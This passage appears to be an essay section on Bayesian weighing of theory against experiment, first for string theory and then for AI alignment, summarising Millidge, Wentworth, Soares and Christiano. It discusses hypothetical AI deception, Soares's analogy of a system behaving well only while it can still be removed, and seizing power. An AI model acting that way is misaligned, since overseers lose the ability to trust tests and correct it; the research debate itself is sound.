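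A failed prediction counts against even a theory that is flexible enough to survive it. Suppose we think string theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the collider has a 60 per cent chance of finding the new particles, and if it is wrong, a 10 per cent chance. When the collider finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the theory is right to

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

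The size of the drop depends on how firmly the theory predicted the particles, so theorists should state this before the experiment.

Part of the dispute was about words. In 2017, Dawid stressed that he had never meant conclusive confirmation and that a theory supported by his arguments still needs tests. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight those arguments deserve. His third argument relies on the record of earlier theories, and *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* questions whether general relativity belongs in that record, because Einstein had both data and competing theories to compare it with.

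### Few attempts in alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn before the first attempt that matters. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), Beren Millidge argues that pure theory goes wrong because the number of possible next steps in an argument grows exponentially, and a theorist without evidence is unlikely to notice a wrong one. Millidge suggests deliberately producing deception and similar failures in models too weak to be dangerous, so that researchers can study those failures. In the invented calculation, this view corresponds to a lower chance that each step is right. If that chance is 80 per cent, a ten-step theory is right with probability 0.11 without checks and 0.61 with them.

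John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that we will probably survive if people can see and fix problems with AI systems as they arise, so researchers should concentrate on situations where this trial and error breaks down. Theory seems especially valuable there, since a theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold, including in conditions nobody has tested. But someone still has to find out whether the assumptions hold. Wentworth's argument is therefore a good reason to study these situations, but not to trust an untested theory about them.

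Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that tests on weaker systems will settle whether more powerful ones are safe. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he imagines testing whether Bob would be a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still remove him, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army. Soares also points out that Newtonian mechanics passed a huge number of tests but would give wrong results for a payload sent at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

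This is the 30 per cent in the invented calculation, and Soares would presumably put it much higher. At 90 per cent, the chance that the theory is right is only 0.39, hardly better than with no checks. Soares wants a science of how AI systems think, developed until several teams have competing theories that predict strange behaviour in advance, so he doesn't conclude that theory can do without experiments. But researchers would need such a theory even to design a realistic test, because they would have to know what makes a laboratory situation resemble a real opportunity to seize power.

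One commenter answered Soares with the example of the Wright brothers. They began with the published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own while improving their gliders. They solved the problem of control only after that. The example supports alternating between theory and experiment, but the brothers could try again after a glider crashed.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, separates two claims that he thinks the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky often confuses. He agrees with the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the second, that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then, because they already have toy models of alignment failures and standards for understanding neural networks that current methods don't meet. Even in the example of Bob, people could learn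 from a failure, since a mock dictator who abuses his power has failed the test, regardless of how much good behavior would have shown.

Some people who favour experiments doubt that formal theory will contribute much. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of ARC's work on heuristic arguments because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". ARC has since beaten sampling on random networks, but not on the trained networks that developers need to understand, so the objection still partly holds.

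*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) applies the doubt about weak systems to both theory and experiment, since theorists and experimenters all work on a substitute for the real problem and hope that their results carry over. The essay disagrees with Wentworth for treating it as fixed whether trial and error will fail, because developers could make each new model only slightly more capable than the last and test it where a failure would do limited harm. In the calculation, this would lower the 30 per cent by bringing the test system closer to the target.

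According to the essay, this would require much less competition between companies and countries. Christiano is also more worried about institutions than about the science. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so a failed check may not stop them from building a more capable system.
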